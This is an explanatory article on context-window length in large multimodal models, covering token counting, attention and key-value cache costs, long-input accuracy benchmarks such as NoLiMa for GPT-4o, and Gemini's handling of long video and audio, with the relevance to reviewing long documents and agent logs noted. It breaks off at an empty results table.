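# Context window length in large multimodal models and the oversight of long documents and conversations

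## Tokens, context windows and the cost of length

A context window is the most material an AI model can take into account at once when it produces an answer. A large multimodal model is a neural network that accepts pictures, and sometimes sound and video, as well as text, so this material might be a contract, a film, a conversation that has run for months or the log of a long programming job. Developers measure the window in tokens, the units in which the model reads and writes. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, had a window of 128,000 tokens, and the leading models of late 2026 have about a million.

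Length affects safety as well as convenience. The training that makes a chatbot decline harmful requests has to keep working through a conversation of several hundred messages. Companies also use safety classifiers, separate models that label text as safe or unsafe, and monitors, which are models or people that read the record of an AI agent's work to look for harmful or unauthorized actions. Those records can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Whether a model can check one depends on whether the record fits in its context window and how well the model uses the text there.

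### From text, pictures and sound to tokens

Google's *Understand and count tokens* explains that a token can be a single character such as "z" or a whole word such as "cat", and that a long word is split into several tokens. The full set of tokens a model can use is its vocabulary. Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google DeepMind, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. Software splits the text into tokens from this vocabulary, and the model looks up a long row of numbers for each one. All later calculation uses those rows.

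Google estimates that 100 tokens correspond to 60 to 80 English words. The ratio depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and can change between versions of the same product line. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's developer page for a September 2026 model, equates a million tokens with about 555,000 words, compared with about 750,000 under the company's older tokenizer. The nominal window stayed the same size but holds about a quarter less text. For the same reason, comparing two makers' windows by token count alone can mislead.

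Images and sound are converted differently from text but end up in the same sequence. In most Gemma 4 models, according to Google DeepMind, an encoder (a smaller network that runs before the main one) turns an image into rows of numbers like those for text. The 12-billion-parameter version has no encoder and converts raw patches of the image and raw stretches of the sound wave directly. Developers choose how many tokens an image gets, from 70 to 1,120, and Google DeepMind recommends the high settings for documents and small print. A video becomes a series of still frames, so at one frame a second, a minute of video takes about 4,200 tokens on the lowest setting and 67,200 on the highest. Small print that 70 tokens cannot represent is lost before the image reaches the main network, so a larger context window cannot recover it.

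### What counts against the window

Nearly everything in a session takes up space in the context window: the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, attached files, tool results, and the model's own replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification of the company's September 2026 model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, divided into at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. The output limit also covers reasoning, the intermediate text the model writes before its answer.

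Conversations fill the context window faster than users may expect, because a model retains nothing between requests. The chat software therefore resends the earlier messages with each new one, so the hundredth message arrives with the previous ninety-nine and all the replies.

### Attention and the square of length

Attention is the operation by which a model relates tokens to each other. The network consists of layers, often several dozen, and in an ordinary attention layer each token goes through four steps:

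1. The layer computes three short lists of numbers from the token's row: a query, a key and a value.
2. It multiplies the query with the key of every earlier token, and with the token's own key, and adds up the products. The result is one score per pair of tokens.
3. It converts the scores into weights that are all positive and sum to 1.
4. It adds up the values of all those tokens in proportion to their weights, and uses the total to update the token's row.

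In symbols, for the token at position i and an earlier token at position j, with d the length of the query:

score(i, j) = (query i · key j) / √d

weight(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / the sum of e^score(i, m) over all positions m up to i

The first token needs one comparison, the second needs two, and the token at position n needs n. An input of n tokens therefore needs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, or about n²/2 when n is large. That is about 8.6 billion comparisons for 131,072 tokens (which makers often round to "128K") and about 550 billion for 1,048,576 tokens. An input 8 times as long therefore needs about 64 times as many comparisons.

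Those figures are for a single attention head (one set of queries, keys and values), and a large model has many heads in every layer. Computation for the whole model grows somewhat less steeply, by a factor between 8 and 64, because each layer also contains a part that processes every token separately, and that work grows only 8 times. Attention's share of the total increases with the length of the input.

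### The key-value cache

When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of everything before it. Recomputing them at every step would be wasteful, so the software stores them. This store is the key-value cache. It turns the work for each new token into a single pass over the saved entries, and it moves much of the burden from computation to memory. Its size in bytes is

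2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and the head dimension is the length of each. A large model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. At 131,072 tokens the cache takes about 43 gigabytes, and at 1,048,576 tokens about 344 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one conversation that filled the larger window would need more than four of them, not counting the memory for the model itself.

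The formula also shows how engineers can shrink the cache. Using only eight key-value heads already does this, through the common practice of letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. With 64 separate sets, the cache would be eight times as large, about 2.7 terabytes at the full million tokens. Storing each number in one byte rather than two halves the cache size. Gemma 4's full-attention layers use unified keys and values, which removes the formula's factor of 2.

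A provider can also keep the cache after a request ends and reuse it when the next one starts with the same text, which is called prompt caching. The discount gives some idea of how much work this avoids. OpenAI charges $10 per million fresh input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $1 for cached ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the November 2026 model, lists $8 for fresh tokens and $0.20 for cached ones, one-fortieth as much. The saving is large for long conversations and agents, because almost all of each request repeats the last.

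### Longer positions, fewer comparisons

Attention alone takes no account of order, so shuffling the earlier tokens leaves a layer's weighted sum unchanged. Models therefore need a position encoding, and a common choice is rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It arranges the numbers in each query and key in pairs, treats each pair as the hand of a clock, and turns the hand by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the layer multiplies a query with a key, only the difference between their angles matters, so the score reflects the distance between the tokens. The hands turn at different speeds, so that fast ones distinguish neighboring tokens and slow ones distinguish distant passages. With 128 numbers per head and the usual base setting of 10,000, the slowest hand needs about 54,000 tokens for one full turn. If the training texts ran to 8,192 tokens, that hand turned only about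 54 degrees, and longer inputs produce angles that were absent from training. Developers can divide every position by a constant, so that 65,536 tokens fit into the angles of the original 8,192, though this blurs the order of neighboring words. They can also reduce the speed of mainly the slow hands and barely change the fast ones. In both cases they usually train the model further on long documents. Gemma 4's full-attention layers use a variant called proportional RoPE, which turns only a portion of the pairs.

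Stretching positions makes a long input possible but doesn't reduce the computation or memory it requires. Designers reduce both by having the model make fewer comparisons between tokens. In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to the most recent tokens, 512 or 1,024 of them in Gemma 4. Google DeepMind alternates these layers with full-attention layers and makes the last layer a full-attention one. Information from further back still reaches a token through the full-attention layers, or by passing from one sliding-window layer to the next. If 64 of the 80 layers in the worked example had a sliding window of 1,024 tokens, the cache for a million tokens would shrink from 344 gigabytes to about 69, nearly all of it in the 16 full-attention layers.

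Sparse attention keeps the whole input available but fully compares each new token with only some of the earlier ones, selected by a fixed pattern or a quick preliminary scoring. If it selects 2,048 tokens each time, a million-token input needs about 2 billion full comparisons per head instead of 550 billion. The preliminary scoring still takes some computation, and the cache usually has to stay complete because any token may be needed later. When someone uses a model to search a long record, there is also a risk that the selection will miss the one line that matters, leaving the layer to work without it.

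### Windows on offer in late 2026

The largest general-purpose models have converged on context windows of about the same size. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in November, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends it for the hardest projects. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry, gives the new model the same window and input limit as its predecessor. The figure for Anthropic's newest Fable model comes from *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon comes from AI Toolbox (2026), a company that sells browser extensions for chat products and compiles the makers' published limits.

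| Model | Context window, in tokens | Figure from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 input | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 input | TrustList |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,000,000 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,048,576 | AI Toolbox |

None of these context windows is much larger than those available to developers in 2025. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* lists 1,048,576 tokens for that older model, which accepts text, images, audio and video. The two OpenAI models and the two Claude models in the table accept only text and images, so they can use a recording only as a transcript or a set of still frames.

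The price of filling the window has changed more visibly, and it differs between companies. For any request with more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input price and raises its output price by half for the whole request. At the standard rate, an input of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, one of 273,000 costs $5.46, and a full 922,000 costs $18.44. Anthropic dropped its surcharge for two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A request of 900,000 tokens costs the same per token as one of 9,000, according to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. Providers may also cap attachments separately from tokens, and Anthropic raised its limit on images or PDF pages in a single request from 100 to 600.

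### The programming interface and the chat product

All these figures apply to the API, the interface through which developers connect their own software to a model. People who use the same model in a chat product often get a much smaller window. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists a total window of 27,000 tokens for the instant models on ChatGPT's free plan, and estimates that this leaves room for about 12 pages of the user's text. The rest holds system instructions, saved memories if the user has them switched on, and the model's internal processing and reply. At 500 words a page, 12 pages would be roughly 8,000 tokens, or less than a third of the total window.

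Paid plans have larger context windows. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026) lists the following totals, copied from OpenAI's plan comparison on September 9, 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2. Instant models answer immediately, and reasoning models work through intermediate steps first.

| ChatGPT plan | Instant models | Reasoning models |
| --- | --- | --- |
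| Free | 27,000 | varies |
| Go, Plus and Business | 54,000 | 256,000 |
| Pro | 128,000 | 400,000 |
| Enterprise | 128,000 | 256,000 |

A Plus subscriber who chose GPT-6 Astra in September therefore had about a quarter of the window that a developer had with the same model. Google's Gemini app, by contrast, offers the full million tokens on the Pro and Ultra plans, 128,000 on the AI Plus plan and 32,000 without a subscription, according to AI Toolbox. Memory use is a likely reason for the small free windows, though probably not the only one. In the 80-layer example, 27,000 tokens need about 9 gigabytes of cache, while a million need 344. A safety experiment that feeds a model half a million tokens through the API tests something that most ChatGPT users cannot do, and it does not show what happens when their much smaller window overflows.

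### When the window fills, and before

When a conversation no longer fits in the context window, chat products usually drop the oldest part, which is called truncation. AI Toolbox reports that ChatGPT mostly does this silently, and only sometimes stops with a notice that the conversation has reached its maximum length. The old messages stay on the user's screen, so the user may refer to an instruction or a disclosure that the model no longer receives. Coding agents more often use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary.

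A model can become less reliable as its input grows, well before the context window is full. This decline is called context rot. The attention formula may contribute to it, because the weights must always sum to 1 and every added token takes a share. Suppose that one earlier token is relevant and its score is 10 higher than the scores of all the others, which are equal. That token receives 96% of the weight in an input of 1,000 tokens, 14% at 131,072 tokens and about 2% at 1,048,576. To keep 96% at the longest length, it would need a lead of about 17. Real models have many heads and can learn sharper distinctions than this, so the calculation illustrates the difficulty but does not predict how badly any model will do.

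Effective context is the input length up to which a model still does a given task about as well as on short inputs. It depends on both the model and the task, so a model may have a long effective context for finding a name and a short one for noticing that two clauses a hundred pages apart contradict each other. Anthropic writes in its announcement for Opus 4.6 that a million tokens matter only if the model can recall the right details and reason across them. In Google DeepMind's results for Gemma 4, the largest model in the family scored 66.4% on a retrieval test with inputs of 128,000 tokens and the smallest scored 19.1%, although that length is within the advertised window of both. Some of the gap presumably comes from the small model being weaker at any length, and only a comparison with its own scores on short inputs would show how much of the gap is due to length.

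## GPT-4o reading long documents

Researchers asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model of May 2024, the same questions in inputs of under 1,000 tokens and in inputs that filled its 128,000-token context window. Its accuracy fell from almost perfect on the short inputs to just over half on the long ones.

### What fits in 128,000 tokens

GPT-4o's 128,000-token context window covers input and output together. The model could write up to 16,384 tokens in one reply, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, the April 2025 announcement of a successor. A user who left room for the longest possible reply therefore had 111,616 tokens for everything else. A page of 500 English words has about 3,000 characters, or 750 tokens at four characters per token, so about 148 pages of plain text would fit, enough for a short book or a large commercial contract with some of its schedules.

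A scanned page reaches the model as a picture. OpenAI's *Images and vision*, a guide for developers, gives the rule for GPT-4o at the high-detail setting:

1. Scale the image to fit within a square of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels.
2. Scale it again so that the shorter side is 768 pixels.
3. Count the tiles, squares of 512 by 512 pixels, that it takes to cover the result.
4. Count 170 tokens for each tile and add 85.

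GPT-4o shrinks an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 768 by 768 and covers it with four tiles, two across and two down, so the image uses 4 × 170 + 85 = 765 tokens. A US letter page ends up at 768 by 994 pixels and uses the same number, about as many as its text would. An A4 page is taller in proportion and ends up at 768 by 1,086. It extends 62 pixels past the second row of tiles, so it needs six tiles and uses 1,105 tokens. The 111,616 tokens can hold 145 scanned US letter pages or 101 A4 pages.

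Image resolution affects legibility as well as token count. A letter page 768 pixels wide has about 90 pixels to the inch, so ten-point type is about 12 pixels high and a seven-point footnote about 9. At the low-detail setting, every image uses 85 tokens and the model receives a version of 512 by 512 pixels. By token count alone, more than 1,300 pages would fit in the context window at this setting, but ten-point type would be only about 6 pixels high.

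OpenAI's newer models count patches of 32 by 32 pixels instead and keep more of the detail. A page image of 1,800 by 2,400 pixels takes 765 tokens in GPT-4o but 57 × 75 = 4,275 patches at GPT-5.5's default setting. Some models also apply a multiplier to the patch count. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives 1,229 tokens for a 1,024 by 1,024 image, or 1.2 per patch. Even at one token per patch, a million-token window holds only about 234 such pages, compared with 167 in GPT-4o's full window, so most of the added room for scans can go to sharper images rather than more pages.

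ChatGPT users on the free and Plus plans had a smaller context window than developers. While GPT-4o was the main model, the window was about 8,000 tokens on the free plan and 32,000 on Plus, and only the Pro and Enterprise plans offered all 128,000. A Plus subscriber could fit about 42 pages of text, minus the space taken up by the conversation and the answer. For longer files, ChatGPT relied on retrieval, in which software splits a document into passages, searches for those that resemble the question and gives the model only those. This may work well enough for a question about one known topic, but a request to find everything unusual in a contract gives the search little to match.

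### The position effect

By the time GPT-4o appeared, researchers had known for a year that a model's answer could depend on where the relevant passage was in the input. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions from historical Google searches, each with a set of short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage in each set contained the answer, and the others were the most relevant passages without it that a search system could find. The researchers then moved the answer passage to different positions without changing the rest.

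With 20 passages, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the answer came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages, it answered 56.1% correctly from its training alone, so accuracy was slightly worse with the answer in the middle of the input than with no input passages at all. The inputs were small, averaging about 2,900 tokens in a window of about 4,000. A version of the same model with a window four times as large scored almost identically (54.1% for the tenth position), which was early evidence that a bigger window doesn't by itself improve the use of what is in it.

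In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested pure lookup by filling the input with pairs of random identifiers and asking for the partner of one of them. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly, while the larger-window GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at its worst position among 300 pairs. Putting the request before the data as well as after it raised its score to 100%. A question that comes only at the end can't influence how the model processes the documents before it. Repeating the question barely changed the results on the Wikipedia questions, however, which suggests that matching a string is a different problem from recognizing a passage that answers a question.

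The U-shaped curve has not held up as a general rule. *HELMET* (2024) retested position in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models favored the most recent text and often did better with material in the middle than at the beginning. Many users took the 2023 result as advice to place important material first, but that advice is unreliable for other models and lengths.

### NoLiMa: questions that share no words with the answer

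Developers usually demonstrate a long window with a needle test, in which they insert a sentence (the needle) into a long text and ask the model about it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which tests models on whole novels, objects that the needle is easier to find because it is unrelated to the text around it. The question also usually repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the right place by matching words, without understanding much of the question or the needle. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) set out to remove this second weakness in *NOLIMA*.

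The needles and questions have almost no words in common. In one needle, placed among random excerpts from books, a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, a model has to connect the opera house with the city. In a harder version, the question is about the state of Saxony, so the model also has to connect Dresden with Saxony. Word matching doesn't help with either question.

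The longer the input, the larger the lead in attention score a passage needs to stand out. A word repeated from the question can give the needle a large lead, while an association between a city and a building is likely to give it a smaller one. Modarressi and colleagues also blame the attention mechanism, and their explanation is supported by a control experiment in which accuracy remained high in long inputs when the question named the opera house directly.

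They tested 13 models whose makers advertised windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At each length they combined 58 pairs of needle and question with five background texts and 26 positions, for 7,540 trials. GPT-4o got these results:

| Input length, in tokens | GPT-4o's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| under 1,000 | 99.3% |
| 8,000 | 89.2% |
| 16,000 | 81.6% |
| 32,000 | 69.7% |
| 64,000 | 62.4% |
| 128,000 | 56.0% |

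GPT-4o's score on short inputs shows that it knew where the Semper Opera House is and could draw the inference, so the decline on longer inputs comes from the added text, not from missing knowledge. Modarressi and colleagues define a model's effective length as the longest input at which it keeps at least 85% of its short-input score. For GPT-4o, that threshold is a score of 84.4%, and the effective length is 8,000 tokens, which is one-sixteenth of the window and about 11 pages of text.

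GPT-4o was still the best of the 13 models at 32,000 tokens. Accuracy fell from 97.3% to 42.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta; from 87.6% to 29.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet; and from 84.9% to 13.7% for the cheaper GPT-4o mini. Eleven models lost more than half of their short-input accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also lost more than half of its accuracy by 32,000 tokens on a set of the hardest questions.

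Position affected accuracy less than the 2023 work would suggest. On the easier questions, accuracy again dipped for needles in the middle of the input, but on questions that needed two links, longer inputs lowered accuracy even for needles near the end. In those cases, moving the important pages would not have prevented the drop.

NoLiMa is an artificial test, and finding a sentence about an opera house among book excerpts is not much like finding a clause in a contract. Headings and cross-references lead to a contract clause, but it also sits among hundreds of others in the same legal style, which could make it harder to pick out. The percentages are better evidence of the decline in accuracy, and of how early it begins, than of how many clauses a model is likely to miss.

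Small models still have the problem in late 2026. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen2.5-7B scores 36.7% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens but only 17.2% at 32,000, where it scores 77.0% on a more conventional question-answering test. Adjusting the position encoding to suit the question, as the paper proposes, raises the NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1%. Companies often choose small models for bulk document work because they are cheap, so the problem still matters in practice.

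### GPT-4o against GPT-4.1

GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 with a window of about a million tokens, and OpenAI published its scores next to GPT-4o's:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-needle conversation test, 128,000 tokens | 31.9% | 57.2% |
| Graph search, under 128,000 tokens | 41.7% | 61.7% |
| Questions on long videos, without subtitles | 65.3% | 72.0% |

In the first test, the input is a long artificial conversation in which the user makes many similar requests, including the same one twice, such as a request for a poem about tapirs. The model must reproduce the reply to a specified one of the two. GPT-4o failed about two times in three. In the second test, the input describes a network of links between random labels, and the model must list every label a given number of steps from a starting point. One pass through the text is not enough, because each step may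 lead to a distant part of it. OpenAI compares this to cross-referencing documents to answer a legal question.

The video test consists of four-option multiple-choice questions about recordings 30 to 60 minutes long. Guessing alone earns 25%, and a few frames may be enough to answer many of the questions, so GPT-4o's 65.3% may be less impressive than it looks beside its other scores. Under the image rule, a widescreen frame in high detail takes six tiles, or 1,105 tokens, so GPT-4o's whole window holds 115 frames, one for every 31 seconds of an hour-long film. Low detail allows a frame every two or three seconds but loses any small text on the screen.

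OpenAI also reported that GPT-4.1 found a single needle at every position in inputs of up to a million tokens. But it scored 46.3% on the two-needle test at that length and 19.0% on graph search beyond 128,000 tokens, a task that requires combining distant parts of the input. On NoLiMa, its effective length was 16,000 tokens, double GPT-4o's but a much smaller fraction of its context window.

According to the announcement, Thomson Reuters tested GPT-4.1 in CoCounsel, its assistant for lawyers, and found it 17% more accurate than GPT-4o at reviewing several documents together. Thomson Reuters singled out GPT-4.1's ability to identify conflicting clauses. The announcement does not give either model's absolute accuracy, so a law firm could not tell from it how many conflicts the models missed.

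### How a missed clause looks to the user

Suppose a hospital group buys laboratory services under a 130-page contract, including schedules. The contract is about 97,500 tokens, which GPT-4o could process in a single request through the API. The group's lawyer uploads it and asks for every circumstance in which the supplier can end the agreement early.

GPT-4o answers in seconds. It lists non-payment, insolvency and an uncured material breach, gives the correct section number for each, explains the notice periods and offers to draft a summary for the board. The grounds and notice periods it gives all come from section 18, headed "Termination". It omits a paragraph on page 94, in a schedule about order volumes, under which the supplier's obligations cease on 90 days' notice if orders stay below an agreed floor for two quarters in a row. That paragraph doesn't use the words "end" or "terminate",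 so a reader has to infer that a supplier without obligations has in effect left the contract. NoLiMa's questions require this kind of inference.

Nothing on the lawyer's screen shows that the model overlooked page 94, since its answer can be word for word the same as one based on a complete search. The file fitted in the window, so there was no error message. The three items are accurate, and checking them will only increase the lawyer's confidence. A junior colleague who had run out of time might have admitted to skimming the schedules, but no step in a model's processing records which pages contributed nothing to the answer.

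Asking a model for sources is of limited help. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to inputs of up to a million characters and requires models to cite the passages that support their answers. A reader can use these citations to catch an invented or misread clause, but not an omitted one, because it has no citation to check.

The lawyer could instead split the contract into 13 pieces of up to 8,000 tokens, GPT-4o's effective length on NoLiMa, and ask the question about each piece separately. That should make the paragraph on page 94 easier to find, but the piece that contains it may lack the definition of the agreed floor, and no single piece would show that two schedules conflict. Whether or not the contract is split, even a low miss rate adds up over a long list of obligations. If a model finds each relevant clause 95% of the time, and its misses are independent,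 it will miss at least one clause in about 40% of contracts that contain ten relevant clauses.

### Retirement and successors

OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and will soon remove it from the API. It first removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests from users, some of whom had grown attached to its conversational style. OpenAI (2026) later scheduled its final removal from ChatGPT for February 13, 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

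Developers have kept access for longer. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026), citing OpenAI's notice, reports that OpenAI scheduled the original May 2024 version for shutdown on October 23, 2026, and the two remaining dated versions for January 14, 2027. GPT-4.1 will shut down the same day as those two, and OpenAI names GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model that reasons by default, as the replacement for both models. Fine-tuned versions, which companies have trained further on their own examples, will stop working at the same time. A firm that built a contract-review tool on one of them will have to test how the new model handles its longest files.

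## Gemini reading hours of video and audio

Google's Gemini models accept video and audio directly, and a million-token window can hold a feature film or a working day of recorded calls. Google showed in 2024 that the models could find one planted frame or spoken phrase in such an input almost every time. They have much more trouble with questions about a chain of events, or about a chart and the text that explains it, even when the material fills only a small part of the window.

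### One frame in ten hours

Google described the planted-frame test in its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5, along with versions for text and audio. For text, the researchers took a long run of essays by the investor Paul Graham, hid a sentence in it giving a "magic number" for a city, and asked the model for the number. For video, they repeated a documentary about AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, until it ran for 10.5 hours, and wrote a secret word on a single frame. For audio, they spliced a few seconds of speech containing a secret keyword into up to 107 hours of other speech.

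Gemini 1.5 Pro found the needle more than 99.7% of the time in all three media at lengths up to a million tokens, and did nearly as well at close to ten million. The public version of the model accepted up to two million tokens.

Finding one frame among about 38,000 is impressive, but the test had the usual weaknesses of a needle test. The caption looked like nothing else in the documentary, and the question repeated the caption's wording. The researchers also put the caption on a frame that the model received, so they did not test the parts of a film that the model never receives.

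Gemini 1.5 Pro did far worse when other passages could be mistaken for the target. The Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the next generation, includes results for LOFT, which tests whether a model can find the documents that answer a question in a large collection. On LOFT's hard retrieval tasks, a later version of 1.5 Pro scored 47.1% at a million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.8% at that length, down from 87.0% on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Its score fell more steeply on a text test with eight similar needles, from 58.0% to 16.4%.

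### How many hours fit in a million tokens

By default, Gemini's software takes one frame from each second of video and discards the rest. Google's *Media resolution*, a guide for developers, gives the current rule for the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models: a frame uses 70 tokens, or 280 at the high setting, and a second of sound uses 25 at any setting. So

tokens per second = frames per second × tokens per frame + 25

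Dividing 1,048,576 tokens by the result gives the longest recording that fits:

| Setting | Tokens per second | Longest recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 95 | 3 hours 4 minutes |
| High resolution | 305 | 57 minutes |
| Default resolution, one frame every two seconds | 60 | 4 hours 51 minutes |
| Default resolution, ten frames a second | 725 | 24 minutes |
| Sound only | 25 | 11 hours 39 minutes |

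In practice the limits are somewhat lower, because the software adds a timestamp every second, and the question and answer also use tokens. Setting aside 65,536 tokens for the answer reduces the default limit to 2 hours 52 minutes.

Gemini 2.5 can fit three hours of video into the same million-token window because each frame now uses fewer tokens. Earlier Gemini models used 258 tokens for each frame and 32 for each second of sound, so a million tokens held about an hour. The Gemini Team trained Gemini 2.5 to do about as well with 66 tokens per frame. Google's token guide still lists 263 tokens per second of video, so a developer who budgets by it will expect a recording to use nearly three times as many tokens as it does at the default setting.

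Audio takes fewer tokens than video but more than text. An hour of speech takes 90,000 tokens as audio. At 150 words a minute, its transcript would take about 13,000, but would lose the tone of voice and any background noise. There is less published evidence on audio than on video. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 6.66% of words wrong on FLEURS, a transcription test in 53 languages, compared with 7.14% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. FLEURS consists of short sentences read aloud, so it doesn't test whether a model can keep track of who promised what in a six-hour hearing.

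### What falls between the frames

Video usually has 24 to 30 frames a second, so at the default rate of one frame a second, the model receives about one in every 24 to 30. Anything visible for a full second will appear in at least one sampled frame, but something visible for a fifth of a second has only a one-in-five chance of appearing. Google warns developers that fast action may lose detail for this reason.

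The Gemini Team reports a demonstration in which Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently recalled a one-second event in a 46-minute video. Recalling an event is a more natural test than finding a caption. At one frame a second, the event appears in one of about 2,760 frames, and a shorter event could fall between frames.

One frame may not be enough to identify an action. If a shop's camera records a hand next to an open bag, the sampled frame looks the same whether the hand is putting something in or taking it out. If the whole movement takes 0.8 seconds, there may be no second frame to show which it was. The soundtrack has no such gaps, so the sound of a crash between two frames may still reach the model.

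The model may also miss small print in video. By default, a still image gets 1,120 tokens, 16 times as many as a video frame. Google recommends the high setting for footage in which the model must read dense text or pick out small details, but that setting cuts the longest recording it can take to under an hour. An investigator who wants to read number plates in three hours of traffic footage would therefore have to split it into at least four requests. A developer who already knows which minutes matter can instead clip them and raise the frame rate.

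### Letting the model choose what to watch

Google's newer alternative, available in its cheaper Flash models, is agentic video processing. The model requests pieces of the transcript, sound or pictures as it works, rather than receiving the whole recording at the start, and decides how closely to sample each stretch. Google says this uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos and improves quality by about 7%. In its example, a one-hour lecture drops from 1.08 million tokens, slightly more than the window holds, to about 108,000.

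PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, noted that the two headline figures come from different tests. Token use fell most on the benchmark with the smallest gain in accuracy, and least where accuracy rose by 7%. On 1H-VideoQA, a set of questions about hour-long videos, Gemini 3.7 Flash answered about 90% of the questions correctly, at roughly $0.10 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 81.0% in 2025 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 72.2%, although the three results come from different set-ups.

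Agentic processing should work best when the question indicates where to look. Someone who asks whether anything unusual happened during a night of security footage gives the model no such indication. Google recommends the fixed frame rate when every frame matters. The API records each piece of video that the model loads, but the entries in Google's sample response contain only an identifier and a signature, with no start and end times. A reviewer with only that record couldn't tell which parts of the night the model had skipped.

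### Following a plot

In a needle test on video, the model answers a question about one frame and can ignore the other 37,999. To follow a plot, it has to recognize the same person in different scenes, keep the scenes in order and work out which event caused which. A model could therefore be excellent at needle tests and still follow plots poorly.

The Video-MME Team, a group of academic and industry researchers, tested the second task in *Video-MME-v2* (2026) with 3,200 multiple-choice questions about 800 videos. Each question has eight possible answers, and the questions come in groups of four. Some groups test one skill in several ways, while others follow the steps of an argument. One group, about a film in which a character fakes his death, covers, in order, the signs that he died, the details that don't fit, the purpose of the deception and the conclusion.

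The scoring penalizes lucky guesses, so every score here is lower than plain accuracy would be. In the first kind of group, the score is the square of the share of correct answers, so getting three out of four right scores 56%. In the second kind, nothing after the first mistake counts, so a model that misses the opening clue gets zero even if it names the right conclusion. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in April 2026, scored 49.4, and the best open model, Qwen3.5, scored 39.1. Human experts scored 90.7.

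These videos average only 10.4 minutes, or about 59,000 tokens at Gemini's current default rate. That is less than 6% of the window, so the gap between Gemini and the experts can't come from a lack of room in the window. The Video-MME Team attributes part of the gap to early errors, such as misreading what is on the screen, that spoil the later reasoning. Reasoning before answering helped models when the videos had subtitles but sometimes lowered their scores when there were none, which suggests that the models rely heavily on words. The comparison between companies is less reliable, because the team had to compress the frames for Gemini and gave GPT-5 only 50 frames per video.

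*Video-HolmesV2* (September 2026), a benchmark on long videos with sound, found that nearly all the models it covers did better on a video's overall theme than on the events in it. The open model Qwen3-VL-235B got 63.7% of the theme questions right but only 48.5% of those about links within an event or between events. A model can often guess a theme from the genre and a few scenes, but not which of two arguments led to a resignation. Users tend to check whether a summary captures what the film was about, which is the part a model is most likely to get right without having followed the story.

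*SagaQA* (Pennec, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on stories longer than any context window, using 200 questions about the American soap opera *As the World Turns*. Each question covers 20 consecutive one-hour episodes and takes about four linked steps to answer, with the relevant episodes typically spread over 13 hours. Under the current Gemini rule, 20 hours of video would take about 6.8 million tokens, more than six full windows. The researchers therefore had small open models break each question into searches and combine the results. Their best method found 44% of the episodes needed for an answer, while a single search found 30%.

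Those numbers do not show how Gemini would do, and the questions also have weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them from episode summaries, and two people checked only 25. The experiment is more useful for showing how a single search fails on a story. The scene that explains a divorce may be a conversation about a loan twelve episodes earlier, which doesn't resemble the question.

### Long documents with charts

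The context window also limits how many pages of mixed text and pictures Gemini can read at once. Gemini uses 560 tokens per PDF page by default, so its window holds about 1,870 scanned pages. Google says that using more tokens per page rarely improves quality on standard documents.

Huybrechts, Ronanki and colleagues (2025) adapted the needle test to such files in *Document Haystack*. They placed needles at various depths in documents of 5 to 200 pages, some as plain text and some as text with an image, and wrote 8,250 questions about them. As in the film test, each answer is in one place.

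*SynthDocBench* (2026), published in July, goes further by including questions that need both the text and the charts of a long document. Its results for four of the eight models were:

| Model | Share of answers correct |
| --- | --- |
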